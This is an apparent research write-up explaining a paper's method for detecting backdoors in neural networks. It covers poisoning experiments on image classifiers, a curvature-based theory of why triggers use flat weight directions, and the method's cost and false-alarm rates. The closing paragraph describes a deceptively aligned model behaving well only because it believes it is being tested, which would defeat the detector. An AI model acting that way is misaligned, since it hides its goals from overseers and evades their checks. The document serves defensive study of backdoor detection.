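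Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They scored each defence on how far it lowered the attack's success rate and how little accuracy it lost on clean images, with 0.5 meaning no net benefit and 1 a perfect result. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the method averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each runtime detector's threshold to maximise its score, which a defender without known triggers couldn't do.

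They do prove a result about an idealised version of the method. Some changes to the weights greatly affect the loss on trusted data ("sharp" directions), and others barely affect it ("flat" directions). A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mostly on flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between two inputs' losses is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

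Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how the loss on input z changes with each weight, H measures the curvature of the trusted loss, and β and γ control the sampling. Σ has the same principal directions as H, so the expression is zero if one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones.

Real gradients are not separated this cleanly, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a sharp direction has curvature 100, a flat direction has curvature 0, and β = γ = 1. Σ then gives the flat direction 101 times as much weight as the sharp one. If a clean input has gradient (1, 0.05) and a triggered input has gradient (0, 1), their correlation is already about 0.45. The paper extends the analysis to allow for such overlap, but the amount in a particular network has to be measured.

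The method also takes more computation than reading activations, because it needs many forward passes and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs less computation first and using this one to confirm its alarms. They mention setting the threshold to allow, for example, 5% false alarms on trusted data. If this were the only detector and one input in a million were a trigger, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms per trigger.

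The defender also has to trust how the model produces its answers on the trusted inputs, not just the answers. For a backdoored image classifier, clean photographs may be enough, and the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger. Detection is harder for a deceptively aligned model. If it gives good answers on the trusted inputs only because it has concluded that someone is testing it, the detector will treat that deceptive reasoning as normal.
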